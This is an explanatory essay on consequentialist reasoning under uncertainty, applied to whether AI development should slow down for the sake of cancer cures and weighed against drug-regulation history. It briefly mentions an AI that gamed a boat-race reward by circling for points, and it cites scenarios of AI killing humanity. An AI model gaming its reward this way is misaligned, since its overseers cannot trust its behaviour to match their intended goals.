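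Lenman objected that this reasoning assumes a principle of indifference, which requires equal confidence in possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Stated without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The book is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of one half for red. But it could also be red, blue, yellow or any of several other colours, which suggests a much lower probability for red.

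Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle of indifference is false but thinks that some restricted version must be true. Researchers interpreting a medical trial commonly start by treating the possible results evenly, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for taking a doctor's advice. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Mason is less optimistic about defending the principle but similarly concludes that we can't do without it in practical reasoning, so giving it up would mean giving up rationality altogether. If two stories match at every step, except that one begins with helping and the other with not helping, the case for giving them equal probabilities is about as strong as it could be.

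Others question what follows from our ignorance, even if it is as extensive as Lenman claims. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. A sceptic says we can't know what the world outside our minds is like, but few people conclude that it doesn't exist, and Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than this. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether we can reliably track it. These replies defend consequentialism as an account of what is good and right, but people who want advice still depend on the argument about expected value.

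### Reasons on both sides

Greaves herself describes a gap in that argument. Sometimes there are reasons to think that one action's indirect effects would tend to be much better than another's, and also reasons to think that they would tend to be much worse. If it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other, Greaves calls the case complex, in contrast to simple cases like that of the old lady.

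Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators measure the benefit mainly by counting the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. Saving a child also affects the size of the population, because the child may grow up to have children and because parents may have fewer babies when more of them survive. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Greaves also mentions a worry that foreign money for clinics makes governments less likely to provide good healthcare themselves. None of these arguments is cancelled by an exactly parallel argument for the opposite conclusion. Being unable to settle a debate about overpopulation doesn't justify giving each side a probability of exactly one half.

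One response is to represent the donor's beliefs by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 10 units, and its expected indirect effects are −30 on a pessimistic assignment and +20 on an optimistic one. The donation is then worth −20 or +30, compared with 0 for keeping the money. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every assignment, so the donor may give the money or keep it. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any assignment, so giving and keeping the money are both wrong.

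Greaves finds both answers too shallow to explain why such decisions are uncomfortable. If both choices were simply permitted, the donor could toss a coin and feel no worse than someone choosing between two equally good meals. She thinks a third rule, on which it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible, comes closer to explaining the discomfort. But she also takes seriously the possibility that the discomfort needs no deep explanation, since most people manage to decide which job to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine, even though the reasons on both sides are inconclusive.

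Andreas Mogensen reached a stronger conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness*. He argued that if we admit how little we know about indirect effects, and accept something like the liberal rule, it is hard to justify the rankings of causes that effective altruists recommend. A commenter in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that rational people should always have sharp probabilities. The commenter argues that even someone who starts with a wide range should be able to name an average, and that these averages will vary between problems. The commenter adds that the same doubts would apply to decisions about one's own interests.

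A sharp probability does produce an answer, but a small change in the probability may reverse it. In the bednet example, the donor should donate if she gives the pessimistic assignment 59 per cent of the weight, but keep the money if she gives it 61 per cent. Nobody can judge the effects of population growth that precisely. She should probably still act on the best estimate available, since refusing to choose amounts to keeping the money, but she should not have much confidence in that estimate.

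*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails. It is hard to find a purely simple case. For example, people who see someone help an old lady may become a little kinder, and it is less plausible that seeing someone walk past her would make them kinder. But the distinction still seems useful as a matter of degree. The effect on onlookers is small and probably good, while saving many children may have a large effect on a country's population, which could be good or bad.

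### One consideration that reverses the rest

Sometimes nobody has yet thought of the effect that matters most. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a walker in a forest who carefully adjusts her direction and how much water she carries. She then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, so her adjustments were worthless. A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that would overturn a plan in this way if the planner took it into account.

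Bostrom's longest example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, so funding it looks like a good idea. But terrorists could use it to make weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps funding it is a bad idea. If responsible people don't develop it, irresponsible people will, which is a reason to fund it after all. But the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare for the dangers.

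Now suppose that nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and that a project takes longer if it starts from a lower level of knowledge. Starting immediately would then allow the most time for preparation. But superintelligent machines might be able to remove the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology couldn't do the same for superintelligence. It would be better for the machines to come first, so people should oppose the funding. However, opposing it would antagonise the scientists whose co-operation they need, and a small group would do better to make friends with them. The verdict has now changed six times, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why it couldn't change again.

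The sequence exaggerates the problem because it treats each new argument as settling the whole question. A proper sum would add each argument to the earlier ones, and many would be too small to change the sign of the total. But some are large enough. If others would develop the technology anyway, refusing to fund it prevents none of the weapons and only changes when they arrive and who has them first. Someone who left out that fact could estimate everything else correctly and still choose the wrong policy.

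Bostrom suggests acting cautiously, especially where an action would be irrevocable, and putting more effort into finding the missing considerations. He also thinks people should change their estimates less than a new argument seems to justify, because another argument may soon point the other way. Caution can mean waiting for more information, which can be valuable, but waiting is also a choice and its effects count too.

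### Standards and methods

Bostrom points out that a chess computer has a similar difficulty. It can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces each side has left. A move is still good because it helps to win the game, even though the computer selects it by these signs. Governments use economic growth and unemployment as similar rough signs.

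Ethicists call this the difference between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Bentham and Sidgwick recognized it, and R. E. Bales made it the subject of a 1971 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers don't calculate the forces before each shot. If calculating would often lead people to the wrong answer, then by the same criterion they ought not to calculate.

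Peter Railton argued in 1984 that the best way to make decisions is an empirical question and may vary from one situation to another. The English philosopher R. M. Hare had suggested in 1981 that people should usually follow their moral intuitions, which evolved to lead them to acts with good results, at least in the circumstances they are likely to meet. On this view, a parent who pulls a child out of the road without thinking is acting as a consequentialist should want.

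The criterion can still be used to choose between methods and improve them, so critics go too far when they object that separating it from the method leaves consequentialism with no role. An investor who wants the highest return, for example, may find that the best method is to buy an index fund instead of picking shares. Jackson's example of the doctor Jill raises a more serious difficulty. If the criterion is actual consequences and the method is expected value, following the method means that Jill does something she knows is wrong by the criterion. The division is easier to accept if the criterion is also expected value, and the method is whatever tends to achieve it with a reasonable amount of time and effort.

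### Applying the sum to rules

Rule consequentialists make the rightness of an act depend on the consequences of a rule. In one version, an act is wrong if the consequences would be bad if everybody did it. This absurdly implies that it is wrong for a couple to choose to have no children, because the species would die out if everybody made that choice. In a better version, an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose acceptance would have better consequences than the acceptance of any incompatible rule.

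A rule can do better than case-by-case judgement even when most of the judgements are correct. Suppose officials let 100 medicines skip their trials because they feel sure that each one is safe. They are right in 95 cases, and each of those early approvals saves 20 lives. In the other five they are wrong, and each mistake kills 500 people. The early approvals save 1,900 people and kill 2,500, so a rule against skipping trials would have saved 600 more lives.

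The objection to rule consequentialism is that it makes the 95 good decisions wrong along with the five bad ones. An official who knew that her case was one of the 95 might fairly ask why other people's mistakes should make her own decision wrong. Rule consequentialists reply that it is arrogant to think ourselves less likely to make mistakes than others are. But that is a reason to doubt that she knows, and an act consequentialist can also accept it. If officials who feel sure are right only 95 per cent of the time, the expected value of each exception is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 500 = −6 lives. The two theories disagree only when the official has better evidence than her own feeling of certainty.

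In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) uses a related idea against Lenman. She argues that statistical theory gives us good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the effects of any single act. This argument suits governments, which make the same kind of decision many times and can compare the results.

### What a policymaker can leave out

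A private person deciding whether to help a stranger has good reasons not to try to add up every effect. The calculation would take longer than helping, and she would probably get it wrong. A government has staff and usually some time, and it can spread the cost of a study over everyone the policy affects. If a policy affects ten million people, a £100,000 study costs a penny per person.

The argument from cancelling lets officials ignore an effect only if they have no reason to expect it to favor one option over another. A regulator can therefore ignore the fact that approving a medicine will change which children people conceive, but not the possibility that slower approval will discourage companies from developing new medicines. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable even if it is extremely unlikely under every option, as long as the choice changes its probability in a definite way. Her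 examples of complex cases, where cancelling doesn't work, include large policy decisions such as whether to go to war or to raise taxes for schools and healthcare.

The official still has reason to estimate the effects in complex cases. In the earlier example of the medicine with a rare side effect, approving it now would save 900 more people than waiting two years. Suppose the regulator is unsure how approval would affect public trust in medicines, and thinks the effect could be anywhere from 300 lives lost to 200 saved. Approval is still better across the whole range, by between 600 and 1,100 lives. If the range ran from 1,500 lives lost to 500 saved, the estimate would not show whether approval was better. She has to make the estimate to find out which situation she is in, and if she doesn't try, her ignorance is like Bob's.

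The distinction between criterion and method does give officials some protection. They can be biased, and an official who is free to include any distant effect can usually find one that favours the decision she already wanted. Fixed rules and published methods make this harder, so it may be right for a junior official to apply the approval rules without asking whether each case is an exception.

The people who write the rules can't use this defence. Under rule consequentialism, individuals should follow the best rules, and legislators have to decide which rules those are. They have to compare the deaths a strict rule prevents with the deaths it causes through delay, and compare them again when the medicines or the trials change.

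## Arguments that count only one side

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a research institute. Supporters say it could find a cure that would save 10,000 lives, and opponents say a virus could escape from its laboratories and kill 8,000 people. Both arguments are one-sided, meaning that they count only an action's benefits or only its harms. Even if both claims are true, the government still doesn't know whether to build the institute.

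She asks for more figures. The chance of a cure is 40 per cent with the institute and 25 per cent without it, because other laboratories are studying the same disease. The chance that a virus will escape is 5 per cent. If she spent the money on clinics instead, they would save 1,300 lives.

| What the minister counts | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| The cure, as if it were certain | 10,000 |
| The cure, at a 40 per cent chance | 4,000 |
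| Minus the 25 per cent chance of a cure anyway | 1,500 |
| Minus the expected deaths from an escaped virus | 1,100 |
| Minus the lives the clinics would save | −200 |

The clinics are slightly better. The supporters left out the chances that the institute would fail or that someone else would find the cure, the danger of the virus, and the alternative use of the money. The opponents' figure of 8,000 deaths also falls, to an expected 400, when multiplied by the 5 per cent chance. The opponents also left out the cure.

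Let G be the value of the promised good, p the chance that it arrives if the agent does A, and q the chance that it arrives if she does B. Then

V(A) − V(B) = (p − q) × G − D,

where D is everything else that favours B over A. When the minister compares the institute with the clinics, D is 400 + 1,300 = 1,700. The larger G is, the more depends on getting p − q right. If the cure would save ten million people, an error of one percentage point would change the answer by 100,000 lives.

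A single effect can still settle the question if it is larger than any plausible total of the others. Suppose the minister's advisers disagree about the exact figures, but are sure that the chance of an escape is below 10 per cent and that the clinics would save at most 1,500 people. D is then no more than 2,300. If the institute would raise the chance of a cure from 25 to 60 per cent, it would save 3,500 lives in expectation, and she could approve it without further study. But she needs an upper limit on everything the supporters left out to do this, and their conviction that a cure matters more than anything else doesn't provide one.

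### The promise of a cure for cancer

Cancer kills almost ten million people a year, and executives of AI companies often mention it when they explain why they are building more powerful systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the case at length in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, with millions of copies working together. He thought they might fit a century of progress in biology into a decade or less and cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent.

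Amodei didn't present this as a complete argument for speed. He wrote in the same essay that most people underestimate the risks of AI as well as its benefits, and he discussed obstacles that intelligence alone can't remove, such as slow experiments and scarce data. But he expected clinical trials to get shorter, partly because they take longest when a drug barely works. In 2026 he called for the industry to slow down.

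The American investor Marc Andreessen went much further in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* quotes its central claim: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Andreessen added that deaths are a form of murder if the AI that could have prevented them was stopped from existing.

Slowing down could be right even if every slowdown led to deaths, because it might prevent more deaths than it caused. Andreessen's claim that every slowdown leads to deaths is also too strong. A month's pause in training a chatbot does so only if it delays something, such as a treatment, that would have saved someone in that time. Calling these deaths murder doesn't strengthen his argument. A consequentialist can agree that a death we fail to prevent is as bad as one we cause, but must then give equal weight to deaths caused by a hasty release.

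OpenAI gives figures for the size of the possible benefit. Cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide, and the cost of developing drugs doubles about every nine years. These figures suggest G is enormous. They don't show how much more likely a cure would be, or how much sooner it would come, if AI companies went faster. OpenAI also reports that clinical trials now take nearly 7.5 years on average, and critics cite this length as a reason to expect slow progress.

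### How much of the wait is thinking

One of these critics, Emilia Javorsky, is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. She published an essay on the subject in early 2026, and the institute released an audio version, *AI vs Cancer*, that March. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she argued that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds cancer research back.

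Companies developed Covid vaccines quickly, she said, partly because people show symptoms within seven to ten days of exposure, so trials can produce results soon. Most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. Researchers can already cure many cancers in mice, but more than 90 per cent of the treatments that look promising in mice fail in people. AI may generate thousands of new drugs, but researchers would still have a limited number of patients to test them on.

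Javorsky also thinks technology companies overestimate how much data is available. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because scientists had spent decades adding known structures to a shared database. The United States has no comparable national collection of genetic data and scans from cancer patients.

All this bears on p and on when the cure would arrive, but the length of trials matters less than it may seem. If a cure must go through 7.5 years of trials whether a human or a machine discovers it, those years cancel out of the comparison. The comparison then depends on how much of the remaining wait is spent on thinking and how much on testing.

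Suppose researchers are 65 years from a cure. If they need 57.5 years to find the right drug and 7.5 years to test it, AI that did the finding ten times as fast would deliver the cure in about 13 years. If they instead need five years of thinking and eight 7.5-year rounds of trials, each depending on the results of the one before, the same AI would deliver the cure in 60.5 years.

Amodei's forecast is plausible if the truth is closer to the first version, or if AI can reduce the number of rounds. The failures in mice are evidence for the second version, because they suggest that researchers can learn much of what they need only by testing drugs on people. But Javorsky also praises AI systems that predict whether a new drug will be toxic. If these systems let researchers skip trials that would fail, they would reduce the time spent on testing as well as on thinking.

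Some of her other evidence is weak. She said that medical knowledge once doubled every 50 years and now doubles every 73 days, although the number of new treatments has stayed flat. According to the Center's corrections, the paper behind these figures gives no method for reaching them. Doctors can now cure hepatitis C and, in effect, some leukaemias, contrary to her claim that nobody has cured a complex chronic disease. The arguments about trials and data don't depend on either claim.

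The American journalist Kelsey Piper has doubts of a different kind. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, introduces a public debate between the two of them for the magazine The Argument. Piper argued that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are good at tasks whose results can be verified, but that curing cancer involves many tasks whose results can't. She had already asked for evidence in her article *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* (2026). There she recalled a paper by an MIT doctoral student which claimed that scientists with AI tools had discovered 44 per cent more materials than those without. The paper turned out to be fraudulent, which removes a number that supporters might have used but doesn't show that the tools have no effect.

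Jerusalem Demsas was cautiously optimistic that AI could help cure cancer, and her best argument concerns early diagnosis. Nearly all patients with localized breast cancer live at least five years after diagnosis, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to other parts of the body. She thinks that if AI found more cancers early, doctors would be well on the way to curing the disease in the epidemiological sense.

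Survival rates can exaggerate this benefit because they are measured from the date of diagnosis. A woman whose cancer will kill her at 70 survives for three years if doctors find it at 67 and for six if they find it at 64, even if the earlier diagnosis doesn't lengthen her life. Demsas's notes also cite better evidence from a trial called MASAI, in which AI software contributed to a 12 per cent fall in the number of breast cancers found between screenings. That figure isn't measured from the date of diagnosis, so it avoids this problem, but it is not a count of deaths.

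Some parts of "curing cancer" are much more likely to come soon than others. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Fortune (2025) that he expected AI to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. But he would bet against AI being able by then to design new drugs in real time for patients whose tumours resist every treatment.

### What would come anyway

The promise also covers several kinds of AI. As Demsas explains, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools such as AlphaFold. Greg Brockman of OpenAI describes a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalized cancer vaccine for his dog. She reads Amodei as relying on AI that trains better AI until it can solve almost anything. A slowdown that applied only to the most powerful general models could delay what Amodei hopes for without taking away AlphaFold or ChatGPT.

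80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) makes the similar point that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and researchers could go on finding medical uses for existing ones. In the formula, those discoveries raise q along with p, so they don't count against the slowdown. It can also take a long time to make use of a discovery. According to Demsas's notes, hepatitis C drugs cure 95 per cent of patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment.

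Javorsky wants money to go to specialized medical AI and better data instead of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at nearly everything. Her example of better data is the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. In the interview she put spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026, compared with $7.2 billion for the US government's National Cancer Institute.

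She is right to ask what else the money could do, but these two figures don't measure the opportunity cost. The second covers only one agency and leaves out drug companies' research budgets. More importantly, investors build data centres because they expect a profit. If a government stopped them, they might put the money into property or oil. To show that the race costs cancer research $100 billion, she would have to show that cancer research would otherwise have received the money.

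A government could also pay for a national cancer database without slowing down the AI companies. If more powerful AI would help even a little against cancer, patients would benefit more from that combination than from the database and a slowdown. To justify a slowdown, Javorsky therefore needs to count the harms of superintelligence as well as the weakness of its promised benefit. She accepts this, and told the interviewer that people have to "complete the risk-benefit analysis".

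But she oversimplifies that analysis when she says that specialized tools don't carry systemic risks. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, describes MegaSyn, a company's drug-discovery program. In 2022 a researcher reversed its aim to see what would happen, and within hours it had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. The risk may be much smaller than that of a superintelligence, but the analysis should still include it.

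### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Amodei once mentored, wrote the reply that deals most directly with harm, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). She is 35 and carries a mutation that gives women a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40. She had her ovaries removed a few weeks before writing the piece.

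Pierson shares Javorsky's doubts about speed. A chess program can play against itself endlessly and learn from every game, but data on cancer are finite, and it would be unethical to experiment freely on patients. Still, she is certain that AI will contribute to a cure. If that were the only effect of more powerful systems, she would welcome them.

Her objection is that society isn't ready for the other effects. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the company feared that someone might use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Harms and benefits therefore aren't always separate, since a system's danger can force its owners to withhold the benefits that were supposed to justify it.

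According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson would wait longer for medical advances if the delay gave society more time to deal with the effects of AI on work, inequality, surveillance, war and people's sense of meaning. Her willingness to wait carries some weight because the delay would harm her too. But a patient with a year to live has just as much at stake and might answer differently. Her case would also be stronger if she estimated how much of this harm a slower pace would prevent, since society could spend an extra five years arguing about surveillance and be no better prepared for it.

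Even a cure for cancer is probably not valuable enough to make the other effects of faster AI development irrelevant. About eight billion people are alive today, so if going faster raised the chance that AI would kill them all by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, or about eight years of cancer deaths at the present rate. Anyone who thinks the promise of a cure settles the question has to show that the added risk is much smaller than one percentage point.

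### When people count only the danger

The calculation doesn't settle the question in favour of people who fear AI, because a slowdown might reduce the risk by much less than one percentage point. A reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation, about as many people as die of cancer in a month. The figure could be far larger, but only for those who also count future generations, who may never exist.

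Warnings about AI often omit these numbers. An Ethics Unwrapped article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, on how an AI could manufacture lethal bacteria so that everyone would drop dead "inside the same second". The quotation describes how disaster could happen but includes no estimate of its likelihood. The same article describes an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles because docking in a harbour earned it points. This is good evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their designers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that such a mistake will kill everyone.

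A better-known warning does include a probability. In the New York Times in 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10 per cent chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. The comparison drew on a 2022 survey in which about half of the AI researchers who replied put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more. Critics have pointed out that few of the invited researchers took part.

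Even if we accept the 10 per cent, the comparison leaves out the reason for flying. Nobody would take that risk to go on holiday, but someone with a fatal illness might take it to reach the only hospital that could save her. Staying at home is also safe in the comparison, whereas a company that stops building AI may still suffer the consequences if its rivals continue. In one respect, the comparison understates the case against AI companies. Passengers choose to fly, but the companies would be taking the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who would refuse it.

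In her 2023 essay "The Costs of Caution", Piper tried to give a fair account of the harm caution could do. She was answering a man on Twitter who had objected that people with terminal illnesses didn't have time for a moratorium on AI. Piper favoured a slowdown, but she agreed that people could die because of it. About 150,000 people die every day, and she argued that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. Instead of tens of thousands of leading medical researchers, the world might have the equivalent of hundreds of millions with AI. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer.

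Piper still wanted to go slowly, because the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover seemed too high. The essay doesn't estimate how far a slowdown would reduce that risk, so readers can't check whether it would be worth the sacrifice, but they at least know what she is prepared to give up. Her later scepticism about cancer research doesn't contradict the essay, because in 2023 she was writing about AI that could do everything human scientists do, and in 2026 she doubted how much language models could achieve.

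### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, which is part of many laws and treaties, officials should take feared harms seriously before anyone has proved them. Andreessen lists the principle as an enemy in his manifesto and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. This may be a fair criticism of the strongest versions of the principle, but not of the weaker ones.

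Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this version, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Consequentialists can accept this, because they already count uncertain harms in proportion to their probability. The limit to cost-effective measures also brings the costs of prevention into the comparison.

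A group of scientists and campaigners proposed a stronger version in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. They wanted people who propose an activity to bear the burden of proof, and wanted precautions even when science had not fully established cause and effect. On the strongest reading, nobody may do anything that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids every option. The regulator with the new medicine can't satisfy it, because patients may die whether she approves the medicine, refuses it or waits for more tests. Similarly, AI companies can't prove that their next model will be safe, any more than their critics can prove that a slowdown won't lead to deaths.

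Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing out on what they could have had. Someone could reply that the burden of proof should fall only on whoever introduces something new. But if deaths from inaction matter as much as deaths from action, consequentialists need a further reason to accept that rule.

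The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). Following John Rawls, he argued that it is sometimes reasonable to use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Gardiner thought this was reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and risk unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that far-fetched scenarios don't rule out useful projects.

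These conditions avoid Sunstein's objection, since they often single out one option. They also resemble the exception for a single effect that outweighs all the rest, because someone who cares little about the possible gains has already judged them to be small. Caring little about the gains is the hard condition to meet in the case of AI. A healthy 30-year-old may care little whether a cure for cancer comes in 2040 or 2050, but many patients would die because of the delay. If the slowdown leads to deaths we find unacceptable, the cautious option doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum either.

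Daniel Steel gave a different answer to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that a precautionary rule must specify how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it. He also required consistency, meaning that a rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it because of the precaution's own dangers. A rule that bans anything with some chance of causing deaths fails this test, because it would forbid both building advanced AI and slowing it down. A rule that applies only to activities with a scientifically credible way of causing human extinction might count against building the AI but not against slowing it down.

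But someone can choose those thresholds to get the answer they want. A rule that excludes every harm short of extinction excludes deaths from cancer, however many there are. An official who uses it still has to explain why those deaths shouldn't change the decision. Steel's second requirement, efficiency, reduces this problem because it favours whichever consistent and effective precaution has the smallest downsides. If limits on the largest general models would remove the danger, the rule doesn't support stopping a program that reads mammograms.

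## What a delay costs

Even a precaution aimed at exactly the right systems may delay some benefits. The size of the loss depends on how quickly people would have adopted the new technology, whether it works, and what they can use in the meantime.

### A benefit curve moved to the right

Suppose a new drug would save 2,000 people in its first year on sale, 6,000 in its second year, as more doctors learn about it, and 10,000 in every year after that. A regulator can approve it now or in two years.

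| Year | Saved if approved now | Saved if approved in two years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 and later | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The delay leads to 20,000 more deaths, which is the number of lives the drug saves in two years at its full rate. During the two years of delay, 8,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Another 12,000 die after the late release, before the drug reaches its full rate, because it still has to go through its slow start.

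Let b(t) be the number of lives the drug saves per year once it has been on sale for t years. On a graph, a delay of D years moves this curve D years to the right. By some later date T, the prompt drug has been in use for T years and the late one for T − D. The late drug therefore misses the last D years of the curve:

loss = ∫ b(t) dt, from t = T − D to t = T, which is about B × D

if the benefits have levelled off at B a year by then. One-off costs, such as building a factory, fall due either way, so a delay saves only the interest on them.

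The loss is larger if the delay also postpones later inventions. Suppose researchers use what they learn from this drug to make a better one, which saves 15,000 people a year. If the better drug also arrives two years late, the total loss rises to 30,000 lives.

### Correcting the estimate

B × D assumes that the drug works, that patients have no other treatment, and that each month of waiting for approval means a month without the drug. A better estimate is

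p × (1 − s) × B × k × D,

where p is the chance that the drug works, s is the share of the benefit that people would get by other means, and k is the number of years of use lost for each year's delay in approval.

Suppose the drug has a 0.6 chance of working, nothing else treats the disease, and k is 1. Two more years of testing would then lose 0.6 × 10,000 × 2 = 12,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that there is a 0.1 chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 30,000 people, and that the tests would find it in time. The tests would then save 3,000 lives in expectation, too few to justify the delay. To justify it, the side effect would have to kill more than 120,000 people. If an older drug would save three in ten of the same patients, the delay would lose only 8,400 lives in expectation, and the threshold would fall to 84,000 deaths.

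People can also do harmful things while they wait. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) points out that before a Covid vaccine was available, Americans turned to measures that no drug regulator had tested, such as closing schools. He thinks the closures badly harmed children's learning and did little to stop infection. The effect on infection is disputed, but any harm the closures did should be counted as part of the harm of waiting for the vaccine.

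Mulligan assumes that k is about 1, because delaying approval by some months delays manufacturing and distribution by about as long. But the American government paid companies to make Covid vaccines before approval, and by the end of December 2020, less than three weeks after the first authorisation, they had distributed at least 14 million doses. When factories can build up stocks before approval, k is less than 1. It can also be greater than 1, since a farmer whose seed is approved a month after planting time loses a whole season.

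In his simplest estimate for a six-month vaccine delay, Mulligan multiplies half a year by 500,000 American deaths a year and 90 per cent effectiveness. That gives 225,000 deaths, which he values at $2.1 million each, or $0.47 trillion in total. The estimate doesn't account for people who refuse the vaccine. It also treats the death rate as constant, although deaths came in waves and infection gave many people some immunity, so the true cost depends on which six months people went without the vaccine.

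### Postponed or lost for good

A two-year delay to the drug in the table results in a one-time loss of 20,000 lives. A permanent ban results in the loss of 10,000 lives in nearly every year until something better comes along, or almost 300,000 over 30 years. Describing a delay as if it were a ban therefore exaggerates the harm. But a delay can turn into a ban if the company runs out of money and gives up. And for a patient who dies waiting, the loss is permanent even if everyone else gets the drug two years later.

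The difference between a delay and a ban also depends on discounting, or giving effects less weight the later they happen. At 3 per cent a year, an effect 24 years away counts for about half as much as the same effect today. Discounting money makes sense because money invested now will grow. Giving a death less weight simply because it will happen later is much more controversial. Sidgwick held that the date of someone's happiness can't affect its value, which rules this out.

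If a benefit of B a year would go on for ever, its discounted value is B/r, where r is the discount rate, and a delay of D years costs

(B/r) × (1 − e^(−rD)).

Discounting greatly changes the estimated loss from a permanent ban but hardly affects the estimate for a short delay. If 10,000 lives are lost each year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the loss from a permanent ban is equivalent to about 333,000 lives today, and the loss from a two-year delay to about 19,400. Without discounting, the loss from the ban would grow without limit, while the loss from the delay would be 20,000 lives.

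Discounting also reduces the weight given to harms that a delay might prevent. At 3 per cent a year, a disaster 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as one today. But Bostrom (2026) finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that discounting can also favour waiting when most of the hoped-for benefit lies centuries ahead and the danger is immediate.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

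Thalidomide is the best-known example of a drug whose delay did more good than harm. European doctors prescribed this sedative to pregnant women in the late 1950s, and thousands of them gave birth to babies with deformed limbs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking for more evidence that the drug was safe, until the manufacturer withdrew its application to sell it after the news from Europe.

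The law Kelsey used already required proof of safety, but the scandal helped Congress pass new rules in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained control over the design of trials and no longer had to decide within 180 days.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the American economist Sam Peltzman estimated what these rules had cost consumers. He used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the rules, but companies introduced only 16. He estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to consumers and subtracted the money that the law had stopped them from wasting on useless ones. He found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on consumers' spending on drugs.

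If most of the missing drugs had been useless, losing them would have done little harm. Peltzman checked this against evaluations by the American Medical Association. Even on assumptions that exaggerated the waste from useless drugs, that waste offset only about a third of the benefit from new drugs, and the proportion was about the same before and after the law. Committees that chose drugs for public patients in Illinois and California were also no more likely to pick those the FDA had certified as effective.

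Critics have suggested other reasons for the decline. The discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easiest opportunities, and thalidomide may have made companies more cautious even without a new law. The number of important new drugs may not have fallen. Introductions of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to changes in the market, but he had only 15 years of data to fit the model.

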